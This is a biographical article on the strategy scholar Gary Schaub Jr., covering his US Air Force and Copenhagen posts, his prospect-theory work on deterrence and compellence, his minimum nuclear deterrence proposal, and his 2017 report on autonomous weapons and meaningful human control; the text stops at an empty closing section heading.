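# Gary Schaub Jr.: from US strategy scholar to Copenhagen defence researcher

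## Education, posts and publications

Gary Schaub Jr. is an American scholar of military strategy. He taught and did research at US Air Force institutions, joined the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies in December 2011, and left for the Pentagon in 2019 to advise on officer education. His best-documented work before Copenhagen deals with deterrence, the use of threats meant to stop a target from taking an action it has not yet taken.

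Schaub's name also comes up in debates on military artificial intelligence because of *In, On, or Out of the Loop?*, a 2017 Centre for Military Studies report that he wrote with Jens Wenzel Kristoffersen. The report, written for Danish decision-makers, covers weapons with autonomous functions, which can perform some tasks, such as selecting or engaging targets, without a human directing each step. The Centre's *New Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) quoted its statement of the policy problem, which was how to keep "meaningful human control", or more than nominal control, over these weapons. Judging by his dated publications, Schaub took up new military technology only after he moved to Denmark.

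### Education and Air Force posts

The fullest account of Schaub's career is *Dr. Gary Schaub, Jr*, a one-page official biography from 2023 on the website of the Council of College and Military Educators, an association for educators who serve military students. He took a bachelor of science at Carnegie Mellon University, a master of arts at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and a doctorate in public and international affairs at the University of Pittsburgh. The biography gives no years for the degrees and no subjects for the first two. Neither it nor Copenhagen's notice of his departure gives the title, year or supervisor of his dissertation. By 2004 he was publishing on the psychology of threats. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, cites a 2004 article by Schaub for the idea that people's aversion to losses may stiffen their resistance to a demand that they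 act. It is unclear whether that article grew out of his doctorate.

The biography also lists Schaub's posts without dates, apparently with the newest first. The earliest appear to be in Pittsburgh, where he was an adjunct instructor of history at Chatham College and a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for International Studies. The next three were at Air University, the US Air Force's organisation for educating officers, at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. He was a visiting assistant professor at its School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, a research fellow at its Air Force Research Institute and an assistant professor of strategy at its Air War College.

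Teaching at such places is part of professional military education, the schooling of serving officers in strategy, leadership and war. Much of it resembles civilian graduate school. According to the National Defense University's *Biographical Data Book* (2024), over 2,000 people a year earn graduate degrees or certificates at the university's five colleges, including civilian officials, foreign officers and people from industry. In *Educating for Joint Warfighting* (2024), the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask military schools to nurture "intellectual agility and strategic insight" in future commanders.

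The Air War College takes senior officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels. Air University's *Department of Leadership and Warfighting* describes an airpower course in which students examine how air forces should prepare for future conflict alongside the other services and allied countries. The department's chair lists nuclear weapons and strategic deterrence as advising interests, so Schaub's specialty was an ordinary one there.

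The School of Advanced Air and Space Studies is smaller and more academic, and its students are mid-career officers who write a master's thesis. *Hollow Threats* (Schore, 2015) is a typical thesis, in which an Air Force major studies why coercive diplomacy fails. James Forsyth, who had written with Schaub on nuclear forces, was one of the two scholars who approved it. The Air Force Research Institute did research for the service. Its director, a retired lieutenant general, is listed directly below Air University's commander on the masthead of Strategic Studies Quarterly (2013), the Air Force's strategy journal.

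The only outside report that helps date these years is a March 2010 post on the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, *USAF Col Salzman US should drastically and unilaterally reduce nuclear arsenal*, which placed Schaub on the faculty at Maxwell. It discussed an article in which Schaub, Forsyth and Colonel B. Chance Saltzman, then head of strategic plans and policy at Air Force headquarters, argued for a much smaller nuclear arsenal. The blogger was surprised by where the argument came from, since the Air Force's war colleges "are not known for their independence and free-thinking". That is one outsider's opinion, and the article itself is some evidence against it. In 2016 Strategic Studies Quarterly reprinted the article, *Remembrance of Things Past*, in an issue for US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces.

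Schaub's official biography omits a fellowship at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2011), a set of project outlines from about October 2011, lists him as a fellow there. His project was doctrine for nuclear deterrence with a minimal arsenal. He writes in the outline that he had contributed to an existing Pentagon document, the *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept*, so his work with the military had gone beyond teaching. The outline describes work still to be done, but Schaub had a job in Copenhagen within about two months, so the fellowship must have been short or have overlapped with the new post. He may have held it on leave from the Air War College, which the Copenhagen centre gives as his previous employer.

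The biography also lists work as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does studies for the US Defense Department. The entry is undated and comes between the Air War College and Copenhagen, but such consulting can be done alongside a full-time job.

### The Centre for Military Studies

The centre was twenty months old when Schaub joined. It had opened on 1 April 2010 in the university's Department of Political Science, after a decision by the parties to the Danish defence agreement, the multi-year deal in which parties in parliament settle military spending and priorities. Centre for Military Studies (2013), the report of an international panel that reviewed the centre, describes its predecessor, the Danish Institute for Military Studies, as an independent unit at the Royal Danish Defence College. The politicians moved the work to a civilian university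 and kept paying for it from the defence budget.

It was small, with a 2012 budget of about 10 million Danish kroner, 9 million of it from the Ministry of Defence, and a core group of about six scholars. Officers worked beside them as military analysts. One of the officers, Major Esben Larsen, told the student and staff newspaper *University Post* in "Little-known uni fact # 1" that combining academic and military expertise gave better policy recommendations.

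The centre's researchers do academic research and what the centre calls policy research services, which are analyses for the ministry and for the parties to the defence agreement. The University of Copenhagen's job notice *Researcher(s) at the Centre for Military Studies* lists "commissioned analytical tasks" for both clients among the core duties. A 2010 contract between the ministry and the centre set four broad themes, including the function and purpose of military capabilities. Within those themes, many topics came out of conversations with the people who would use the results. A report from the centre is therefore weak evidence of what its authors would have chosen to study on their own.

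Draft reports go through internal and external peer review, according to *Mars på Jorden* (Kristensen and Hoffmann 2015), a report on Danish land forces. The published version carries a standard notice that the report is an analysis based on research methods and that its conclusions should not be taken as the views of the Danish government, the armed forces or any other authority. A report on drones that Schaub co-wrote carries the same notice. His recommendations on autonomous weapons were likewise advice to Denmark, not Danish policy.

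The 2013 panel judged the centre's research independent, even though the centre depends on the defence budget. Its evidence was weak because it came from a survey of satisfied users, including the ministry and the armed forces. They credited the centre with good scientific conduct, and the panel reasoned that good conduct entails independence. The panel's own recommendations suggest that it saw some risk. It wanted the university's leadership of the centre made clearer, an advisory board in place of the steering committee, and permanent core funding from both the university and the ministry. It also thought that closer ties with researchers abroad would help keep the centre from becoming part of "the establishment".

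The panel also found the centre's themes too vague and recommended more specific ones, chosen with the existing staff's expertise in mind, including "Technology and the Changing Character of War". Schaub's reports on drones (2014) and autonomous weapons (2017) fit that theme well, but no document shows that the panel's list led to either report.

The arrangement has continued since he left. Under the defence agreement for 2018–2023, the centre received 10 million kroner a year, plus 15 million over the six years for work on international law, according to the Centre for Military Studies' *About the centre*. The agreement for 2024–2033 continues the grant, which is the largest that the university's Faculty of Social Sciences receives. When the Centre for Military Studies (2024) reported the renewal, it had a new director, Kristian Søby Kristensen, Schaub's most frequent co-author in Copenhagen.

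### Publications in Copenhagen

Schaub came to military technology through drones. In *Long Time Coming*, published by the Centre for Military Studies in March 2014, Schaub, Kristensen and Pradhan-Blach compared how the United States, Britain, France and Denmark had developed unmanned aircraft and fitted them into their forces. They wrote it for the parties to the defence agreement. Its summary treats drones as the next step in the evolution of airpower, continuing older efforts to find and strike targets from far away at little risk to one's own side. Schaub was already familiar with airpower from the Air War College.

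The same three authors, Kristensen, Pradhan-Blach and Schaub, also wrote about Denmark's own choices. The Danish debate at the time covered the ethics of unmanned systems and whether and how the armed forces should use them, and the three addressed the second question. The Centre for Military Studies' *Unmanned and Unarmed* is similarly practical, advising the government to ask before investing which tasks drones suit best, what the entire system costs beyond the aircraft, and what changes in doctrine and operations they require. Schaub and Kristensen extended the comparison to Canada in a journal article, *But who's flying the plane?*, and found that Denmark and Canada had both been unprepared for the demands of the war in Afghanistan, though Canada eventually used drones effectively. The stated aims of this work concern buying drones and learning to operate them. They largely omit the question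 of how much a machine should do without a human, which became central only in 2017.

Schaub's other subjects in these years were varied, as one might expect at a centre that had half a dozen scholars and served a ministry. With four colleagues, including the centre's then director, he wrote a report on defence cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries (Breitenbauch, Kristensen and colleagues). *Disruptive militære teknologier*, which he wrote alone in Danish, considers military technologies that could upset existing ways of fighting, together with Denmark and the world order. Neither publication has a firm date. He co-edited a book on private military contractors in 2016 and was sole editor of *Understanding Cybersecurity: Emerging Governance and Strategy* in 2018. The second book's subtitle combines strategy, his old field, with governance, the question of who makes and enforces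 the rules. On 11 April 2018 he lectured about the centre at NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, which the university's research portal records as Schaub (2018), in *Denmark*.

When he left Copenhagen, Schaub said that "military personnel and technology" had been key areas of his research there. According to his official 2023 biography, he produced scores of shorter publications. The subjects listed there range from airpower, strategy and nuclear deterrence to the military profession and European security, but do not include autonomous weapons. Judging by that biography, his work related to debates on artificial intelligence seems to have been a small part of his output.

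### Return to US government

On 5 July 2019 the centre announced that Schaub would take leave from Copenhagen from 1 August to become senior adviser on professional military education to the US Secretary of Defense. The biography gives the job a more modest title, senior adviser for professional military education in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the large civilian staff that helps the secretary run the department. It also describes the Copenhagen post in the past tense, so he seems to have left that post by 2023.

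Schaub explained the move in the Centre for Military Studies' *CMS Senior Researcher appointed to Pentagon Post* (2019). After years of advising from outside government, he wanted to influence defence policy more directly. He said that American military schools teach more than 10,000 military personnel a year, many from allies and partners such as Denmark. He called military leaders experts in "organized violence" who act for the state and its citizens, and argued that they need a high level of education to bear that responsibility effectively and ethically.

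By 2023, his duties had widened beyond advising on officers' education to include overseeing two programmes that help service members gain civilian qualifications and experience. The Defense Department's credentialing programmes offer certificates and apprenticeships in fields from information technology to heavy equipment operation. According to *DoD Credentialing Programs*, by the department's education support agency, DANTES, more than 1,700 credentials match enlisted careers. The other, SkillBridge, lets service members work for a civilian employer during their last 180 days in uniform, as the U.S. Army's *Through SkillBridge, DOD provides boost to Southern Border mission* explains.

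Schaub had also been acting director of voluntary education programmes and acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for force education and training. Caroline Baxter held the latter, a senior policy post, by June 2024, according to MilitarySpot's *Program Arms Military Officers With Private Sector Perspective* (2024). None of the duties listed in Schaub's biography concerns weapons. His last known position, which the biography gives for 2023, is senior adviser for professional military education.

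## Research on deterrence and compellence

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the study of threats its basic terms in the 1960s, and Biddle (2020) explains them for military readers in *Coercion Theory*. Coercion, which includes both deterrence and compellence, means using threats to influence what another actor chooses to do. A householder who puts up a sign advertising a burglar alarm is trying to deter intruders. A compellent threat is meant to make the target act, for example by stopping or undoing what it is doing. In 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt the military operations they had begun after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal.

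In both deterrence and compellence, the target can refuse and accept the punishment. Schelling contrasted this with brute force, in which an army takes what it wants. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he writes that a threat works only together with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the target can avoid the pain by complying.

Most scholars since Schelling have thought that compelling an adversary is harder than deterring one. One reason is that a deterrent threat can be passive, according to *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises. The coercer can set a tripwire and wait, but to compel, it has to take the initiative. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time. That figure alone cannot show that deterrence is easier. Successful deterrence is hard to count because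 an attack that never came may never have been planned.

Schaub's first known publication on the subject is the chapter "Compellence: Resuscitating the Concept" in *Strategic Coercion* (Freedman 1998), a collection that reassessed Cold War theories of coercion and applied them to cases outside the United States. The title implies that the concept had been neglected, and a later count supports that. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". Authors also used terms inconsistently. According to a briefing from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS 2019), some used "coercion" for compellence alone, while others used "coercive diplomacy" for both kinds of threat.

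### The 2004 article

In *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (*Political Psychology*, 2004), Schaub looked for the source of the supposed difference between deterrence and compellence. He began with their common structure, a demand backed by a threatened sanction. The demand is for inaction in deterrence and for action in compellence.

His next premise concerns expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Under this theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. A target that reasons this way compares the totals for complying and defying, and it doesn't matter whether complying means holding still or acting. If the stakes and the sanction are the same, deterring and compelling should be equally difficult, which contradicts the usual view.

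Someone could still defend the usual view by adding a cost from outside the theory, such as the humiliation of giving in. Under Schaub's third premise, any such outside factor must affect deterrence and compellence systematically and unequally. Humiliation would have to weigh more on compelled targets as a rule, not just in a few crises.

Schaub proposed prospect theory instead, because it derives the difference from the way people evaluate outcomes. In this psychological account of choice under risk, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and weigh losses more heavily. They also treat risk differently for gains than for losses. *Prospect Theory in International Relations*, a student journal article that draws on Schaub, describes a typical experiment in which 80% of respondents preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although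 the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the same sums are losses, most people take the gamble, hoping to lose nothing.

A target of compellence faces a certain loss if it complies, while defiance offers some chance of avoiding one. A target of deterrence is deciding whether to pursue a gain, and the threatened sanction is the only loss it faces.

Schaub used experimental findings to estimate how much effort deterrence and compellence require. He concluded that deterrence takes less effort than expected utility theory predicts and compellence takes more. As the demand and the threatened costs grow, the relative effort needed to deter falls substantially, while the relative effort needed to compel falls only slightly. In his account, the gap between the two is therefore widest in the most serious disputes.

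### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Schaub. Suppose a prize is worth 10 to the target, and the target would lose 20 if the coercer imposed the threatened sanction. The target thinks the coercer will carry out the threat with probability *p*.

Under expected utility theory, a target considering whether to seize the prize expects 10 − 20*p* from defiance and 0 from compliance, so the threat deters it once *p* exceeds 50%. A target that already holds the prize expects −20*p* from keeping it and −10 from handing it over, so it gives in above the same threshold.

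Now suppose that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and that the target judges the prize and the sanction separately. For the target of deterrence, the prize is still worth 10 because it would be a gain, but the sanction now weighs 45. Defiance is worth 10 − 45*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes about 22%. The target of compellence already holds the prize, so handing it over is a loss that weighs 22.5. The sanction again weighs 45, so the threshold is 22.5 divided by 45, which is still 50% because the extra weight applies to both losses.

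Compellence also requires a larger sanction than deterrence. If the target puts the chance of punishment at 50%, a sanction of about 9 is enough to deter it, but a sanction of 20 is needed to compel it.

Schaub's result for compellence is stronger than this, since he found that it takes more effort than expected utility theory predicts. Prospect theory can account for that because it also holds that people feel each additional unit of loss a little less than the one before, so a loss of 20 hurts less than twice as much as a loss of 10. This makes the sanction look smaller compared with the certain loss of the prize. Raising every amount to the power 0.88, an exponent often used with the theory, gives a threshold of 54% for compellence.

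| How the target evaluates outcomes | Threshold to deter | Threshold to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50% | 50% |
| Losses count 2.25 times, prize and sanction judged separately | 22% | 50% |
| Losses count 2.25 times, prize and sanction added together first | 31% | 50% |
| Losses count 2.25 times, judged separately, with amounts raised to the power 0.88 | 24% | 54% |

The gap narrows in the third row, where the target subtracts the sanction from the prize before judging the result and so sees a net loss of 10 instead of a separate gain of 10 and loss of 20. None of these versions reproduces Schaub's finding about stakes, because doubling both the prize and the sanction leaves every percentage in the table unchanged.

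### The reference point and its rivals

The argument depends most heavily on the reference point. If the target of a deterrent threat believes the prize is rightfully its own, holding back feels like accepting a loss, and in the example the threshold for deterring it rises from 22% to 50%. Conversely, a state that has just seized territory and still thinks of it as a windfall may give it up as easily as it would have forgone it.

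Real disputes often have this form, as in an argument Sechser recounts over American threats against China in the 1950s. Some scholars had classed the threats as deterrence because they protected Taiwan. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that from Beijing's point of view they were compellent, since they were meant to force China to accept the division of its country. Prospect theory gives no general rule for deciding whose view counts. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* applies the theory to a formal model of bargaining and considers four plausible types of reference point. An analyst who picks one after learning how a crisis ended can explain almost any outcome, so the reference point has to be chosen beforehand for a fair test.

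Findings about individuals also may not apply to governments. Participants in experiments choose alone and usually for modest or imaginary sums, while a cabinet argues, takes advice and may contain people with different reference points. Schaub's later work suggests he would answer that leaders' psychology matters if a few of them decide. In his 2011 project outline for the Stanton Foundation seminar, he assumed that political outcomes come from the decisions of leaders who estimate costs and benefits. But he included the reactions of domestic audiences among the consequences leaders consider, so the loss that matters may be the leader's own rather than the country's. A leader might, for example, lose office by giving up something that the country barely values.

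Sechser's article introducing a dataset of compellent threats between 1918 and 2001 lists four explanations for the difficulty of compellence, including Schaub's. Schelling argued that the coercer must make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands. Robert Art pointed to honour, because compellence humiliates the target more than deterrence does. In a chapter of *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, Pauly and Weiss (2025) stress that coercers must balance punishment with assurances. Such assurances bear on Posen's point, since a target that expects more demands has little reason to meet the first.

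The dataset contains 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Sechser did not set out to decide between the four explanations. Because the data include no deterrent threats, they cannot show that compellence is harder than deterrence.

Challengers with larger military budgets than their targets succeeded in 36.2% of episodes, while those with smaller budgets succeeded in 59.6%. Loss aversion alone does not explain this, since a province is the same loss whoever demands it. Sechser suggests that reputation does, because yielding to a powerful state is more dangerous when that state can come back for more. Challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5% for those that did not, which fits Schelling's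 point about believable threats. These are simple comparisons, and powerful states may also make harsher demands. Still, they suggest that reputation and credibility affect outcomes in ways that loss aversion alone cannot explain. Schaub's explanation is best seen as an addition to them, since loss aversion would make compellence harder even if reputation and credibility were equal.

Sechser's definition of the cases also limits their use for testing Schaub's argument. To avoid disputes like the one over Taiwan, he defined the status quo by physical possession. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning the other side to drop its claim. Sechser leaves these incidents out because each seizure came before the demand and the other side could comply by doing nothing. This rule makes the coding consistent, but testing prospect theory requires knowing what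 the target saw as the status quo, and a government that lost an islet the day before probably still regards it as its own.

### How many nuclear weapons are enough

Nuclear weapons seem to widen the gap between deterrence and compellence. In Sechser's data, nuclear states succeeded in 18.2% of their compellent threats against states without nuclear weapons, compared with 45.8% for challengers without a nuclear advantage. *Standoffs*, a later study of more than 200 compellent threats, also found that nuclear states are no better than others at compelling. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Downes and Glaser put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30% and argue that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage can sometimes help. Schaub's best-known work on nuclear forces concerns deterrence, where the case for their usefulness is stronger.

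*Remembrance of Things Past*, a 2010 article by Schaub, Forsyth and Saltzman, proposed cutting the US nuclear arsenal to 311 weapons, whether or not Russia also made cuts. A few weeks after it appeared, the United States and Russia signed a treaty limiting each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, about five times as many.

They began with the comparison from the worked example, in which an adversary weighs the expected value of acting against that of holding back. A deterrent threat has to make acting look worse, either by reducing what the adversary would gain, which strategists call denial, or by threatening harm in return, which they call punishment. Nuclear weapons make that harm large, quick and easy to foresee. The three dismissed the objection that real leaders are irrational, arguing that anyone who has risen to lead a state must respond to incentives at least reasonably well.

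They recommended sizing the arsenal by a standard called proportional deterrence. After an attack, the defender must still have enough weapons to do damage roughly equal to what the aggressor could gain by conquest. For Cold War France, that meant being able to kill about 50 million people or strike 100 to 150 major Soviet cities. They also cited China, which they said had about 400 nuclear weapons, only some 30 of them missiles able to reach the continental United States. In their view, that small force already deterred Washington in most situations, so additional weapons added little.

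The proposed 311 weapons consisted of 100 land-based missiles and 192 submarine missiles, each with one warhead, and 19 bombers, each counted as one weapon. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010) explained the total later that year in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics*, their reply to objections. They wanted to keep all three means of delivery because a mixed force is harder to destroy and more flexible. The land-based missiles would form two squadrons of 50, eight submarines at sea would carry 24 missiles each, and the bombers would be B-2s. If an enemy's first strike and technical failures eliminated half of these weapons, the United States could still strike back more than 150 times.

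The figure of 311 therefore comes from a judgement about a sensible force structure. The three did not calculate what damage would be "proportional" to the conquest of the United States, as the French had done for France. In their reply they also moved away from that standard, arguing that leaders are insensitive to exact numbers and that "several" weapons able to survive a first strike would deter even the most aggressive adversary. By that reasoning 311 is more than deterrence requires, and they conceded that "311 may not be the answer". Their general claim that a much smaller force would be enough is easier to defend than the figure that attracted attention.

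Payne (2016), in *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter*, cites the proposal as an example of minimum deterrence, the view that a small force able to retaliate against an enemy's society is enough. Keith Payne, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, gives six reasons for rejecting it:

- Nobody knows the smallest force that will deter, and the answer changes with the opponent and the circumstances.
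- The force must be large and varied enough to survive a first strike.
- Threatening cities means threatening to kill civilians on a massive scale.
- Some leaders value their armed forces or their hold on power more than their cities.
- If deterrence fails, a president whose only option is to destroy cities would invite the destruction of American ones.
- For the same reason, an enemy may not believe that the United States would use such a force to defend its more than 30 allies.

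These reasons do not all count equally against the 311 proposal. Schaub and his co-authors kept the three means of delivery and chose accurate missiles that could hit military targets. This partly met the second reason, since a president would have more options than attacking cities. The moral objection does apply to proportional deterrence, which they described as a threat to population and industry. They had also anticipated the point about allies, but answered it by questioning whether alliances are worth the risk, which will not persuade a government that wants to keep its alliances. Payne admits that both sides are speculating about how opponents will behave, and he prefers a larger and more varied force as insurance.

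Payne's point about what leaders value also exposes a tension between the 2010 reply and Schaub's earlier research. The reply described leaders of nuclear powers as risk-averse and cited the 2004 article for a psychological explanation. Prospect theory predicts that a leader tempted by a gain will avoid risk, but that one who faces a certain loss will gamble to escape it. Payne writes that leaders have often knowingly risked the destruction of their societies for goals they considered more important. A small arsenal might reliably deter an opportunist and still fail against a desperate leader, though it is unclear that a larger arsenal would do better.

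In his 2011 outline, Schaub called most American military doctrine apolitical because it covers how to destroy targets efficiently and presumes that the destruction will serve the political goal. He wanted doctrine to explain how threats and force affect foreign leaders' choices, and he assumed that intelligence analysts could assess how those leaders weigh the consequences. Payne doubts that anyone can do this reliably in a crisis. Confusion over the terms persisted in 2020, when Biddle reported that a draft of the US armed forces' main doctrine publication used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

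## The 2017 report on Denmark and autonomous weapons

Schaub's research on deterrence examined how leaders decide whether to threaten or use force. In Copenhagen he turned to a later stage, when a weapon finds and attacks a target, and asked how much of this a machine should do by itself. He and Jens Wenzel Kristoffersen addressed that question in *In, On, or Out of the Loop? Denmark and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 45-page report that the Centre for Military Studies published on 24 February 2017.

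### Origins

Schaub seems to have come to autonomous weapons through his work on drones and private military contractors. The best evidence is the report's bibliography, though a list of references cannot show what first interested him. He and Kristoffersen cite two of his earlier works, the 2014 drone report and a chapter on controlling contractors from the book he co-edited in 2016. They cite none of his work on deterrence.

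The bibliography also shows that Schaub and Kristoffersen worked on the report for at least fifteen months. They consulted the website of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, in August 2015, and their latest sources are from November 2016. The subject was already prominent when they began. Government experts had met to discuss it at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014 and 2015, and in July 2015 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking backed an open letter calling for a ban. US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work was promoting a strategy of keeping America's military lead through new technology. Schaub and Kristoffersen cite five of his speeches, including one about what the strategy meant for allies.

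It is unclear who chose the topic. When the centre announced the report, it mentioned no request from the ministry and gave no rank or post for Kristoffersen. Like many of the centre's topics, this one may have come from conversations between the centre and the ministry.

### Sophistication and human control

Schaub and Kristoffersen sort weapons in two ways. One is by how sophisticated a weapon's responses to outside stimuli are, which determines whether they call it automatic, automated or autonomous. For illustration, a contact mine, which explodes when something hits it, is at the simple end. A gun that fires when a target's speed, height and course all match a stored pattern is more sophisticated, and a weapon that chooses among several responses as the situation changes is more sophisticated still. Because the differences are of degree, two engineers could reasonably classify the same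 weapon differently.

According to the Centre for Military Studies' summary, Denmark and many of its allies already had weapons of these kinds. The bibliography includes a 2007 Royal Air Force source that describes Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile then in service, as "fully autonomous".

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco uses a narrower definition. Her Danish memo *Folkeretten og dødbringende autonome våbensystemer* (2023), which summarises a later report she wrote for the Copenhagen centre, defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can react to their surroundings without human intervention or supervision, and describes them as still under development. A government using this definition might wait to set a policy until it considers buying such a system, but under Schaub and Kristoffersen's broader definition, Denmark was already late in setting its policy.

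They also distinguish three positions a human can have relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon system finds a target, selects it and attacks. A person in the loop controls the weapon directly, a person on the loop manages it, and a person out of the loop supervises it from outside the cycle.

For Schaub and Kristoffersen, a person "out of the loop" still supervises the weapon, but not everyone uses the term this way. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), a research institute in Copenhagen, published a paper on autonomous weapons in the same month as Schaub's briefing to the ministry. DIIS's *Who is afraid of the killer robots?*, which introduces that paper, describes people in the loop as having sole authority to use the weapon and people on the loop as able to call it in or off. It treats weapons with humans "entirely out of the loop" as a future danger that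 governments might ban. A reader who confuses the two usages could think Schaub and Kristoffersen accept weapons that nobody oversees.

A weapon's sophistication and the degree of human control over it can vary separately. A mine is simple, but nobody directs its explosion once a navy has laid it, whereas a highly sophisticated missile may launch only on an officer's order.

### A warship under missile attack

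A hypothetical example, not taken from the report, can illustrate the three positions. Suppose a frigate's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the ship's defensive gun can hit it only within the last 1.5 kilometres. The crew has 45 seconds to identify the missile and decide what to do before it comes within range. The gun then has 5 seconds to destroy it.

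| Position of the human | What the gun does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Tracks the missile and waits | An operator identifies the missile and orders the gun to fire |
| On the loop | Selects the missile as a target and prepares to fire | An operator manages the engagement and can stop it |
| Out of the loop | Selects and fires at anything that meets preset criteria | The captain decides when to switch on this setting and supervises the gun's performance |

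If the radar detects the missile only 6 kilometres away, the crew has 15 seconds instead of 45. An operator in the loop may then decide too late, especially if several missiles arrive at once. An operator on the loop may accept the gun's choice because it has usually been right. With the crew out of the loop, the gun responds fastest, but it may fire at a friendly aircraft before anyone notices the mistake.

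The last setting still depends on human decisions, but people make them earlier. Engineers decide what the gun will treat as a missile, the navy tests it and trains the crew, and the captain decides whether the danger justifies switching it on. Whether that is enough control depends on how much people can anticipate when they make these decisions.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force. They also saw this as a bad precedent, because governments may come to accept the limited role of today's operators as the standard for other weapons.

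### What makes control meaningful

Schaub and Kristoffersen wanted Denmark to keep meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, above all when the attack could kill. The term was only a few years old. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace it to a 2013 paper by Article 36, a British campaign group, and compare several attempts to define it:

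- Article 36 wanted the people planning and carrying out an attack to have enough information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A person would have to take a positive step to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the result.
- The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, wanted the commander to be fully aware of the situation, to have enough time to think about the target, and to be able to call off the attack quickly.
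- Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough to act lawfully. They also counted the design and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators as part of control.

The choice of definition matters for the frigate. Forty-five seconds allows little deliberation, and a crew that is out of the loop does not deliberate about the individual missile at all, so the out-of-the-loop setting fails the robot arms committee's test. It is more likely to pass Horowitz and Scharre's test, which takes careful design and training into account but also requires a conscious decision to use the weapon. Schaub and Kristoffersen cite Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 paper on the term.

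Their own argument starts from the claim that Western armed forces use force only within an institutional process that keeps it lawful. In practice, this process includes orders, rules on when troops may fire, legal advice and approval of targets by senior officers. They argue that policy should develop both the technology and the institutions, so that procedures and chains of command preserve human control as weapons do more by themselves. On this view, much of the control over a weapon comes from decisions people make before anyone uses it.

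Schaub and Kristoffersen cite Mark Roorda's argument that NATO's process for choosing and approving targets can ensure human control over autonomous weapons. They also cite Mary Ellen O'Connell, who argues that law and ethics require people to make lethal decisions close to the time of the attack. Their own position is nearer to Roorda's. That position suits the frigate, where requiring a human decision at the last moment could get the crew killed. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches a town for hours, because the people who approved the mission cannot know who will be there when it attacks.

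The claim that the existing process keeps force lawful is also too strong if it means the process reliably prevents mistakes. In September 2016, aircraft from the US-led coalition, including Danish F-16s, bombed Syrian government troops in an attack meant for Islamic State. People had chosen the target through the kind of process Schaub and Kristoffersen rely on. According to one of the six news stories they cite on the strike, investigators blamed errors and "confirmation bias", the tendency to notice evidence that fits existing beliefs.

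They also cite two official inquiries into an older Danish accident. On 6 September 1982 the frigate Peder Skram launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile by mistake. According to navalhistory.dk's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*, the missile destroyed four holiday cottages and damaged about 130 more, but killed no one. Both cases show that a human crew and an established procedure are not enough to guarantee control, though neither shows that a more autonomous weapon would have done better.

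More recent evidence from Gaza suggests that a person can be in the loop and still have little control. Trabucco and Larsen examine Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends individuals as targets. It cannot attack by itself, and an analyst has to approve each recommendation. But according to press reports they cite, analysts often spent about 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to check that the target was a man. Trabucco and Larsen doubt that such a brief check serves the purpose of requiring human action. Meaningful control depends on the analyst's time, information and freedom to reject a recommendation.

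### A planning process for Denmark

In 2017, neither Denmark nor most other advanced democracies had a comprehensive policy on weapons with autonomous functions. The United States was an exception, as its Defense Department had issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012. Denmark had taken smaller steps. Its disarmament ambassador had made a statement at the 2015 meeting in Geneva, and in January 2016 the defence ministry was consulting on a draft manual of international law for Danish forces abroad.

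Schaub and Kristoffersen suggested that decision-makers consider a defence planning mechanism for analysing the issue, settling questions of principle and producing a general policy. Defence planning means matching armed forces and equipment to the tasks a government expects them to perform. The mechanism could cover how Denmark buys weapons with autonomous functions, integrates them into its forces and uses them, and who commands and controls them. In the published summary, Schaub and Kristoffersen do not call for a ban or propose buying a particular weapon.

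A planning process has practical advantages over a single declaration. It can deal with weapons Denmark already owns, and officials can revisit it as the technology changes. It also raises the question of control before the government signs a contract, when it can still ask for a different design.

However, a ministry could follow such a process, work out how to buy and operate these weapons, and still put off the hardest choice, which is whether there are targets that a machine must never attack without a human decision. Supporters of a ban would add that planning to buy such weapons makes their use seem normal. Schaub and Kristoffersen did include matters of principle in the proposed process, but left the substance of the policy to Danish decision-makers.

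### Reception in Denmark

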